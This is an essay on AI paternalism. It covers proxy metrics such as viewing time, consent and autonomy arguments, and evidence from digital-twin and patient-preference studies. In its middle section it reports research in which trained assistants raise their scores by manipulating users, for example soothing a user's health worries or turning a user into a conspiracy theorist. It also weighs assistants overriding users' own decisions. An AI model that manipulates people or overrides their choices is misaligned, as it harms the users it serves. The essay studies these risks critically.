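They draw a comparison with a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, the host could more safely guess that the guest wanted more.

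In their model each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next video whenever the last one appealed to it. The reflective self gets a value *v* from each video while it is still interested and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each video, the reflective self wants to go on with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self can still keep the user watching, with probability *m* each time. Kleinberg and colleagues call *m* "moreishness". The expected number of videos watched is

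1/(1 − *q*) + *m*/(1 − *m*),

and the expected benefit to the reflective self is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *mW*/(1 − *m*).

Set *v* at 3 and *W* at 1, and compare four versions of a feed:

| Feed | *q* | *m* | Videos watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
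| Harder still to stop watching | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both double viewing time, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. The platform can't tell from session length which has happened. If it makes the fourth feed any more moreish, the user will be better off staying away, and viewing will drop from 15 videos to none with no earlier sign that anything was wrong.

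Viewing time can be a poor measure of what is good for people even when nobody watches on impulse. A user spends longer watching a long series of instructional videos than one short clip that answers her question, but the clip may serve her better.

Surveys can help. In the model, users of the second feed report more satisfaction the longer their sessions last, while reported satisfaction with the third feed peaks at around 25 videos and then declines. But the model counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this at the outset, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that observation cannot supply normative assumptions of this kind.

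Approval ratings don't measure what happens after the conversation. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer and would get a good rating each time, but repeating it over several weeks could lead the user to put off looking honestly at the relationship. Self-reported mood can mislead too, because a woman in labour or an athlete in a hard training session may feel dreadful while doing something she values greatly. People also get used to improvements, so a lift in mood may not last.

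A health marker can improve without any gain in health. Rizzo and Whitman report that there is no reliable evidence that cutting down on sugary soft drinks leads to weight loss, perhaps because people make up the calories elsewhere. An assistant that tracked only soft drinks would count the reduction as a success even if the person lost no weight.

Later regret looks like a more promising guide to what is good for someone because it includes the person's own second thoughts. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that people can cut regretted viewing time to zero by never using the platform, even if they would have enjoyed some of it, so having less regret does not always mean being better off.

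The savings example from the previous section shows how much harm a bad proxy can do. The average loss was 16 if nobody intervened, and a system that knew each worker's right savings rate reduced it to zero. Suppose instead that the system aims at pension wealth, and that this puts its target for each worker 5 points above the right rate. If it hits every target exactly, every worker loses 25, so perfect personalisation is worse than doing nothing. Less precise targeting would add a loss from random misses, which more data could remove, but the loss of 25 would remain. With these numbers, full correction helps only if the proxy's target is less than 4 points from the right rate.

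### Raising the score by changing the person

A system can also score well by changing what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it scored higher by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging better habits. So it soothes her, and she goes on eating badly. At the end she is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although she might have been horrified at the prospect when she made the request.

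This can happen without any intention to manipulate, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, and changing Alice can raise it as effectively as changing her diet. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each one after that at +100. If the score is the sum of his ratings at the time, it is zero after two conspiracy theories and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. If only his rating at the end counts, one conspiracy theory is enough to give the system a positive score.

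Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same approach can trap other people in theirs. If a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. One uses a single "privileged" set of preferences to evaluate everything, such as those the person would have without cognitive biases, which is close to the idea of a considered choice. This works if the designers pick the right set, but picking it is itself a judgement about what is good for the person. It can also lead to an outcome the person will hate. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and a system that served this ambition would encourage him to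 become one, even though he would dislike the life once he was living it.

The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could come about would be at least as well served, by its own standards, as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out everything except doing nothing. The objective would also rarely permit paternalism, because the person being overridden usually objects at the time. For example, the system could not override Alice's burger order, because the Alice who wants the burger would be worse served by her own standards.

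We can't tell from these toy examples how often real systems influence people in this way. But Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system had full information about the preferences a person might have and how each action would change them. They still found no objective that avoided both unwanted influence and excessive caution, so better knowledge of the user would not be enough to solve the problem.

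### Asking, testing and staying uncertain

An assistant that can't tell whether the ice cream is a lapse could ask. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that asking is enough, because people's assessments of their own values and rationality are unstable. Changing the order of survey questions can change the answers. In one study they cite, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. An answer is also behaviour, so the assistant needs an assumption about how answers relate to aims. But the assumption that people mostly mean what they say about their aims when they are calm is modest, and doctors and friends rely on it every day. An assistant can also ask at noon and again at night, in different words, and give more weight to an answer that stays the same. If the man says he wants to be stopped, stopping him is no longer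 paternalism.

A second approach is to test whether a choice survives new information. Rizzo and Whitman describe an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel told car buyers how much they could save on fuel, expressed the savings as things like trips to Hawaii, and made them pass a quiz on the material. The information had no measurable effect on what people bought. Perhaps the buyers preferred the legroom and acceleration of cars that use more fuel. Allcott and Knittel also considered that buyers might have forgotten the figures by the time they bought a car, or never trusted them. The result makes simple ignorance of fuel costs a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other errors. An AI assistant could improve the test by reminding the buyer of the figures on the day of purchase and, if she disregarded them, asking why.

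A third approach is to keep the system uncertain. *MindZero* (2026) describes a method that infers a user's beliefs and goals from a sequence of actions and carries the uncertainty into decisions about how to help. Its framework builds on a technique that scores each possible goal by how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the user did. This again requires an assumption about how people plan, but uncertainty still makes the system more careful with what it infers. If the two explanations of the ice cream are equally likely, emptying the freezer is as likely to gain 2 as to lose 2. It gains nothing on average and annoys the man, so it would be better to ask him.

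Caution also helps in the savings example. Suppose the system moves each worker only 40% of the way to a target that is 5 points too high. The undersavers end up 0.4 points below their right rate and the oversavers 4.4 points above theirs, and the average loss is 7.84, less than half the loss from doing nothing. If the target is 5 points too low, the average loss is 11.68, which is still lower than from doing nothing. A flawed proxy can therefore still be useful, but if the target is 10 points off in either direction, the same rule does net harm.

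### Proposals to train for long-term well-being

Two papers from 2026 propose changing what developers train AI systems to do. Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for the user's long-term well-being. Users would have to opt in and would choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the assistant disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

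Providers would follow up days or weeks later to ask about regret and progress towards goals, and would use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale in studies. Turning the results into training signals is harder. The easiest option is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement. A more demanding one is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by their results, which means waiting for those results.

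Anderson and colleagues accept that such follow-ups would produce noisy data and could invade people's privacy, and they want the follow-ups to be voluntary and minimal. Their main reply is that current systems already have long-term effects on people's lives, and developers optimise these systems for proxies that nobody checks against those effects.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, say they want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They acknowledge that this could turn into paternalism if a system contains hidden values and steers people towards them in the name of benevolence. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines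 the goals or enforces them.

Both proposals deal with the identification problem largely by letting users choose their own aims. That is sensible, but like the case for AI tools, it offers little support for steering people who haven't asked for it. The proposals are also vulnerable to the problem Carroll and colleagues describe. If a provider rewards conversations that lead to less regret, a system can score well by helping the user decide better or by persuading her that she has nothing to regret. Follow-up questions can't easily distinguish the two, because the system has influenced the person answering them. Anderson and colleagues would set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, which would help to the extent that developers can detect when a system manipulates users or agrees without good reason.

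Even after a user opts in, the AI still has to guess what she wants. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and framing can still steer people. Selecting "coach" is also as vague a request as "help me save a bit more". If the user had her marathon training in mind and the coach starts advising her on her restaurant bills, it is acting on a guess about what she agreed to.

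## Objections that would remain if the AI knew everything

Suppose the coach knows what would make the user's life go best, on whichever account of welfare is correct, and is never wrong about how a choice will turn out for her. The knowledge and fallibility objections then fail. In the notation used earlier, *p* equals 1, so a welfarist should step in whenever *G* > *C*, that is, whenever the gain is larger than the loss from the interference itself.

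Critics can still argue that *C* is larger than it looks, because being managed does harm that appears slowly or in other parts of life. A welfarist can accept that and recalculate. Critics can also argue that some choices are a person's own to make whatever the total, which a welfarist has to reject.

Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests why counting autonomy as part of a good life wouldn't resolve the conflict between welfare and autonomy for everyone. Someone who wants people to have as much autonomy as possible will restrict it now to protect it later, for example by stopping a person from taking a drug that would destroy their mind. Strict Kantians reject overriding a person's decision, even when doing so would leave that person freer in the long run.

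### The insult of being overruled

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong argue that paternalism is disrespectful. Someone who overrules an adult for her own good replaces her judgement with their own because they think hers is inadequate. Shiffrin calls this an intrusion and an insult. Quong emphasises the low opinion it implies of her reasoning, willpower or control of her emotions.

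Cholbi (2016) argues in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that respect means leaving other people's decisions to them, even when a low opinion of their judgment is correct. Being right about what is good for a person therefore doesn't remove the wrong of overriding her decision. Cholbi treats this objection as powerful but not absolute, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong.

The benefit needed to justify paternalism depends on which part of a person's decision-making the paternalist takes over. In Cholbi's example, a recovered alcoholic wants to keep her adult son from drinking. She could shield him from alcohol so thoroughly that he never sees any appeal in it, or she could exaggerate its dangers. If he has already decided not to drink, she could hide a friend's invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks the shielding is the most objectionable as paternalism, because it determines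 which aims he can consider, and hiding the invitation is the least, because it serves an aim he chose. By this standard, an assistant that leaves expensive restaurants off a list needs a stronger justification than one that mutes restaurant adverts for a user who has decided to save.

This ranking helps address Birks's (2014) objection to the view that paternalism is wrong because it demeans people. Birks argues that this view can't explain why some paternalistic acts are worse than others.

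A welfarist can count the hurt a user feels when she discovers that an assistant has steered her. But an all-knowing assistant could steer her without her ever finding out, and on Cholbi's view this would still be wrong. The welfarist has to deny that, and might add that standing by while someone ruins herself isn't very respectful either.

### Can software insult anyone?

Paternalism insults a person because of what the paternalist thinks of her, but software may have no thoughts about her. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, asks whether such a system can be paternalistic at all, since Dworkin's definition requires a belief about the other person's good. He concludes that goal-directed behaviour is enough. An app that pushes its user towards a set pattern of weight and exercise behaves as if it had a view of what is good for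 her.

However, an AI can behave as if it had a view without holding anyone in contempt. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that current AI systems can neither respect nor disrespect people. They compare these systems to a clock, which ought to show the right time but has no duty to do so. The duties fall on the people who make and sell it.

Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, argues that a machine makes a worse paternalist than a person, although it might seem ideal because it can provide the benefit without the insult. Suppose a man with a painful illness has decided to die, and either a robot or a passer-by called Rachel stops him. He can resent Rachel, and she can explain that she cared about him. Resenting the robot would be pointless, which might frustrate him more. Ho also thinks that Rachel's concern for another human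 being gives her a reason to step in that the robot lacks. Fox (2019) argues that genuine care softens the insult of paternalism and partly excuses the paternalist, an excuse that would not apply to software that doesn't care about anyone.

Ho's conclusion holds only if other things are equal. They aren't equal here, because an assistant that knew the user's good perfectly would be far more likely than Rachel to get it right. A welfarist can also count the frustration as a loss of welfare, and in decisions about money that loss may be small, since some people would rather be scolded by a program than by their mother.

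Ho thinks people should direct their resentment at whoever designs or deploys the AI. If the provider's staff decided that the assistant should overrule users about money, they judged those users' decisions inferior to their system's, much as legislators do when they pass a helmet law. The insult is milder than being overruled by a relative, because the staff never singled anyone out. But the assistant might instead begin overruling people because it was trained to maximise long-term satisfaction, without anyone deciding that it should. A user could then accuse the provider of carelessness, but hardly of looking down on her.

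The philosopher Jonathan Parry offers an objection that would apply whether or not the AI knew everything. As LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises it, competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, similar to their right over their bodies and property. On that view, a provider that improves a user's finances without permission is like a stranger who repaints her house while she is out. She can object even if the house looks better, but a welfarist has to say that she has no grounds to.

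### Judgement needs practice

Sunstein's *Liberal AI* answers Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances best. Brendan McCord's reply for the Cosmos Institute rests on a different argument in *On Liberty*. Mill wrote that people exercise perception, judgement and "discriminative feeling" only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used".

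A buyer who accepts a recommendation engine's choice of car may get a better one than she would have picked, but she hasn't had to work out what matters to her in a car. Doing this once matters little. McCord worries that after a decade of it, the buyer could still reject any recommendation but might no longer have the judgement to do so sensibly.

A welfarist can count damage to the user's ability to decide for herself as a loss of welfare. Suppose that overruling her about one dinner gains her 5 units of welfare and annoys her by 2, but also makes her slightly worse at the next 100 decisions she makes alone. If she loses 0.04 units on each of those, she loses 4 in total, and the intervention leaves her 1 unit worse off instead of 3 better off. An all-knowing assistant would take this into account and not overrule her.

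But the assistant could avoid the loss by taking over those 100 decisions too. She would then never need the judgement she had lost, and the sum would be higher if the assistant took over everything. McCord calls this process a ratchet. The more an engine outperforms her, the more sensible it is for her to defer, and deferring puts her further behind. At every step, her measured welfare rises and she remains free to opt out.

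On the experience account of welfare, her welfare may lack nothing at the end of this process. But McCord thinks she has lost autonomy, by which he means authorship of the standards she uses to judge her options. He distinguishes this from agency, the capacity to get what one wants, which the engine may well have increased.

Whether judgement fades in this way is an empirical question. McCord cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams taken without it. But schoolwork, unlike the choice of a career, has answers that a teacher can mark. A closer test would randomly assign people to have an assistant that decides for them, an assistant that only asks them questions, or no assistant. After a year, the researchers would take the assistants away and compare how well each group handled an unfamiliar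 decision.

### Who decides what counts as a bias

McCord also objects to Sunstein's standard of informed, unbiased choice. Applying it means deciding whether dinner out every Friday is a bias or a preference, and McCord thinks the engine will make that decision. As the user follows the engine's advice, her tastes move towards its recommendations. She feels she is becoming more rational, but the engine is evaluating her choices by tastes it helped to form.

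If the user's good is a fixed fact, an assistant that knows it isn't defining her good. But if her good depends partly on what she comes to care about, even perfect foresight may not settle which way to steer her. The assistant might foresee that she will be equally content as a thrifty car owner or as a regular at the noodle bar, depending on how it steers her. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a related point about choosing a direction for one's life or work. Living with such a choice can change what a person values, so she can't learn from a forecast of success what it will mean to become the person who succeeds.

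McCord goes too far in claiming that the engine necessarily sets the standard, because a user could tell it to treat late-night shopping as a lapse and to leave Friday dinners alone. Parents, friends and advertisers also shape what people want, but few are present at every purchase, as the engine is.

### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, adds that personalised nudges are hard for the public to hold to account. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and the next doesn't, they have no shared experience from which to criticise the policy. A general notice that an assistant may nudge its users would help as little as cookie banners do. Accountability would matter less if the assistant were infallible, but the public would have to take that on trust.

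Koralus would rather have assistants that work like a good philosophy tutor. The tutor has opinions, but mainly makes sure that the student has faced the important questions, and the student may reach different answers from the tutor's. The aim is a judgement that would survive further questioning. Suppose a man in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which is also what he would order after long thought. If the delivery app shows a large banner about today's most popular dishes, he may switch for fear of missing out. The banner removes no options, but it leads him to a choice he wouldn't stand by on reflection.

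An assistant could similarly ask the user whether she would still want the car if she moved closer to work. Koralus concedes that manipulators can ask questions too. An all-knowing assistant would make this problem worse because it would know in advance which answer each question would produce, so choosing the question would amount to choosing the outcome. His standard gives some protection because her conclusion would also have to hold up against questions the assistant hadn't picked. Questions also take time, and Koralus accepts that people can't examine everything. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, doesn't need to wonder whether there are better friends at another table.

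A welfarist would use questions wherever they worked, since questions are less intrusive than overruling someone. But if the user has considered every question and still wants the worse option, an assistant on Koralus's model would leave the decision to her, while a welfarist's assistant would overrule her if the gain were large enough.

### People already delegate

Most people let a doctor choose their antibiotics and an accountant prepare their tax return, and they seem no less free for it. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson argue that autonomous decisions always depend on outside supports, such as other people, maps and calculators. They think well-designed language models could strengthen patients' autonomy in deciding whether to consent to treatment. If they are right, relying on support can't be the problem in itself, so McCord needs to explain which supports weaken judgement.

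Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* suggests that, unlike a book, whose argument a reader can check, an opaque algorithm gives a recommendation with no reasons to weigh. People who rely on one may freely make decisions that go against their own values. For example, a manager committed to fair hiring may use a CV filter biased against some applicants. Assistants that explain their recommendations in words reduce this problem, though the explanation may not be what produced the recommendation.

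Delegating choices such as which insurance to buy also frees time and attention for things like friendship, and Koralus accepts that too many decisions can leave people unable to act. Mill praised the person who "chooses his plan for himself", and a plan of life matters more than a choice of insurer. This reply works as long as people keep making their own career decisions and don't hand those over too because they are harder.

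Like the case for AI tools, both replies defend help that people have asked for, not a doctor who slips a patient a sedative.

### Permission given in advance

Some psychiatric patients sign "Ulysses contracts", which authorise doctors to treat them by force during a later episode. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Cholbi says that treating these patients by force isn't paternalistic, because the doctors are acting on the judgement the patients made when they consented.

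Suppose a user tells her assistant in January to refuse any restaurant booking over $40 until she has saved the deposit for a car. When it refuses one in March, it is carrying out her decision. She has no reason to feel insulted, and she used her own judgement when she made the rule.

But the permission covers only what she agreed to. Kühler points out that installing a health app doesn't mean consenting to every way it might influence the user, especially if it later learns to leave out options without saying so. He compares such an app to a friend who has permission to make suggestions and starts hiding things instead.

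People also change their minds. Suppose that in May the user's sister moves to town, and the user would now rather have dinners with her than a car. Ulysses knew that the song would temporarily distort his judgement, but nothing is distorting the user's. An all-knowing assistant could tell whether the dinners or the car would make her life go better, but that knowledge wouldn't settle whether her decision in January or the one in May has authority over her. A welfarist would enforce whichever was better for her, but then her permission would make no difference.

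Requiring a day's notice to cancel the rule would prevent many lapses while leaving the decision to her. A month's notice would protect the plan better, but would hold her to it for longer if she had really changed her mind. Mill thought there were limits on what people could sign away, and opposed letting them sell themselves into slavery.

Permission is also weaker if the assistant encouraged it. An all-knowing assistant might foresee that the user would agree to the $40 rule on the Sunday night after an expensive weekend, but not on the Thursday before. If it asked on Sunday, her agreement would depend largely on the timing. Cholbi, following the philosopher George Tsai, notes that giving someone even good reasons can be disrespectful if they come all at once, with pressure to decide quickly.

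Koralus adds that AI tools could gradually shape the criteria by which people decide whether to use them. A user might then sincerely agree to a rule she would once have refused. It would help to ask her on an ordinary day, have her write the rule herself, and let it expire each year unless she renewed it. But another year of the assistant's advice could influence each decision to renew.

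## Tests of how well AI predicts people and how often it errs

Real assistants are far from all-knowing. Suppose again that a user is saving for a car. An assistant might know what she will choose, such as that she will book the noodle bar on Friday. It might know what works, such as whether a 24-hour wait would cut her spending. Or it might know what is good for her, such as whether she would be better off with the car or the dinners. A paternalist needs to know what is good for her, but most studies test only whether AI can predict choices, because researchers can check a prediction by asking the person.

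### Predicting a named person's answers

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults about their lives for around two hours each. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. In the paper's original 2024 version, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

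Scores of this kind make the model look better than it is. In a later rerun with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Guessing the sample's most common answer to every question was right 59.3% of the time. That is 75% of the participants' own rate, without using any information about a particular individual.

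The interviews did help, though. The model was right 60.4% of the time with only demographic facts, and 72.8% of the time with the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions. An interview contained the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentioned studying full time, for example, the model could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work.

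The same people also played five games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with a stranger. Here the two-hour interviews about their lives did not improve the model's predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with the full record and 0.27 with demographics alone, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Sharing money with a stranger is not much like booking a restaurant, and an interview provides different information from a bank statement, but the games were the part of the study in which people's choices cost them money.

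Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a language model that uses data about a person to answer as that person would. An earlier test of twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions had reported about 72% accuracy, but had not compared them with predictions from demographics alone. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation. They scored each twin by how close its answer was to the person's, with 1 for a perfect match. They also measured the correlation between twins' and people's answers, to see how well the twins predicted who would give higher or lower answers.

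| Information used | Park and colleagues: answers right | Peng and colleagues: accuracy score | Peng and colleagues: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random guess | 35% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, typical answer | 59.3% | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 72.8% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Person's own retest | 79.5% | – | – |

In the new studies, using a person's full record instead of 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correlation rose more, to 0.197, but that accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues illustrate how the correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that has only their demographics might predict 3 for both.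 With their full records, it might predict 3 and 5, which is the right order, but each prediction is still off by one point.

The two teams' results differ partly because Park and colleagues often predicted survey attitudes from other survey attitudes, while Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. An assistant could face either kind of task. Years of restaurant bookings are probably a good guide to the user's next booking, but a poor guide to whether she should move closer to her sister. The model may also matter, since Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-4.1, which was used for most of the digital twins. But when Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, neither gave better results overall.

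### Averages and exceptions

A model can describe a group accurately while being a poor guide to its individual members. For example, if a set of perfect predictions were shuffled so that each person got someone else's, the average and spread would stay exactly right, but the predictions would be useless for any one person. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with digital twins and also tested newer models and richer personal information. The twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying which individuals differed from the average.

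Knowing that 60 of 100 workers save too little would be enough for a government choosing one pension default for everybody, but it doesn't identify the other 40. The case for a personal assistant is that it can also identify which workers save too much.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds a similar problem with personality. Models given samples of a person's writing often produced personality scores close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, though a limited one. Guessing near the average produces small errors overall because most people score near it, but the guesses are inaccurate for people with unusually high or low scores. A rule made for everyone may already suit these people badly.

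More data about a person does not always improve predictions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) compared giving a small model someone's entire survey transcript with giving it a learned summary of the answers relevant to each task. The summary raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of data and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. An assistant with ten years of someone's purchase records would also have to work out which purchases are relevant to a given prediction.

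### Inferring motives from computer use

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer what people need. Their system takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days, records what the person does, and combines these records into guesses about motives. It might find, for example, that someone tries out productivity tools only once tasks have piled up.

Nine participants rated the system's statements about them from −3 to +3. Its guesses about their motives averaged 1.30 for accuracy, compared with 1.72 for statements from an existing system that mostly reported facts. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the guesses much more revealing than the existing system's statements. Twelve other people then rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, actions based on inferred motives scored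 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, and actions based only on the task scored 3.84. Both kinds of action were equally useful for the task itself.

These ratings measure whether people agreed with the system, which is weaker evidence than a correct prediction. People readily recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone, such as horoscopes. One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the system's conclusions, but the study did not test whether the conclusion was true or whether acting on it improved anyone's life.

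One mistake is especially relevant to paternalism. The system detected that a participant spent time cooking with friends while he had research to do, and it treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" he wondered. The system had the facts right but misjudged what was good for him. Zhao and colleagues mention the risk of paternalism and conclude that users' input is important.

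### Relatives and preference predictors

AI can predict people imperfectly and still do better than the humans who now decide for them. When a patient is unconscious, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 studies involving 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. The patients said what they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates independently guessed. More than 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to save or sustain life.

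*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly 68% of the time. Discussing those wishes beforehand did not significantly improve their accuracy. In another study, 78% of surrogates said they paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Some wrong guesses may therefore come from surrogates who were considering what would be best for the patient, not trying to predict what the patient would choose.

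Statistical models do about as well. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographics, another used the kind of information found in medical records, and a third used richer data on personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did. How impressive that is depends on how many people want resuscitation, because if 65% do, answering "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

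Language models get similar results from very little information. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 predicted choices between hypothetical treatments with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers from a patient to 64% with ten, and then levelled off.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to go further and train a language model on a patient's own writing and records. They have not yet finished building or testing such a system. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if the patient's emails show what she wanted, doctors and relatives can read them, and if the emails don't, the model will produce something plausible that at best reflects what people like her tend to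 want. The first claim seems too quick, since a relative may not have time to read twenty years of emails or may miss a pattern spread across hundreds of them. The second claim fits the evidence from digital twins rather well.

Nobody can fully check such predictions, whether from a relative or a machine. An unconscious patient can't confirm them, and Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. Competent people also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion that the AI draft a person's instructions while she is still well enough to correct them. She would be using the AI as a tool, and her doctors would later follow her own instructions.

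Preference predictors are meant for patients who can't decide, but one argument for them might also apply to patients who can. Some ethicists defend the predictors partly because relatives' perceptions are biased. Segers, in *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023), warns that this reopens the question of overruling considered preferences, possibly even those of competent patients, because patients' perceptions can be biased too. Segers does not advocate overruling them and says that doing so would require a much broader debate about what doing good means in medicine.

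Suppose a model predicts that a patient will accept dialysis, but she understands her options and refuses. The model's prediction of her choice was wrong. A doctor could use it to justify overriding her refusal only by treating it as evidence of what she would want on further reflection, or of what would be good for her. The studies of preference predictors did not test whether predictions are good evidence of either. They compared predictions with what people said they wanted, so they treated each person's own answer as correct.

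### Knowing what works

The evidence is much stronger on questions of means. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases and 80% of a separate set of emergency cases.

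*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on a test of Microsoft's AI medical diagnostic system. General practitioners and general internists who could look things up were right in 36% of the complex cases. On the emergency cases, the system was 1.7 times as accurate as doctors. Specialists, who would normally handle the complex cases, did not take part. The cases were simulations, so the study did not show that patients ended up healthier.

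Even so, it is hard to dismiss an outsider as knowing too little when it is right more than twice as often as a general practitioner. This supports weak paternalism, since someone who wants to get better and is treating the wrong illness is making a mistake by her own standards.

But an AI can usually share this kind of knowledge. It can tell the patient what is probably wrong with her, just as a passer-by can tell a walker that the bridge is damaged, and let her decide. Better diagnosis justifies acting without her consent only when there's no time to tell her or she can't understand what she's told. A diagnosis also doesn't settle whether an extra year of life is worth six months of harsh treatment.

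### Whether models have human biases

The fallibility objection would remain even if AI systems had all the facts, because they might still reason badly. The digital-twin studies give some evidence about whether they do, although these studies tested how models imitate people, not how they advise them.

The twins that Peng and colleagues built were often too rational. They tended to give the right answer when a question had one, even if the person they were imitating didn't know it. They also didn't show two effects found in people. In the "attraction effect", adding a clearly worse version of an option makes the original more popular, and in the "compromise effect", people prefer the middle of a range.

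Tests that use famous experiments can be misleading, however. In a classic experiment, twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. They did not show it in a newly designed experiment, so the first result probably came from descriptions of the classic experiment in the model's training data. Tests for present bias have a similar problem. The choice between $100 today and $110 next week is so common in textbooks that a model may only be repeating the textbook answer.

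An AI that assumes people are more rational than they are can misjudge what they want. Suppose a user chooses a pension plan with high fees because she has misunderstood them. An assistant that assumes she understood the fees will conclude that she likes the plan for some other reason, and will treat her mistake as a preference.

Newer models have not solved this problem. In the rerun by Park and colleagues, giving Opus 5.5 richer information about people roughly halved seven of eight known distortions, such as exaggerating how closely people's opinions match their politics. It did not reduce the eighth, excessive rationality in the money games. Training a smaller model on other participants' choices didn't help either, because that model tended to overestimate how much people would contribute.

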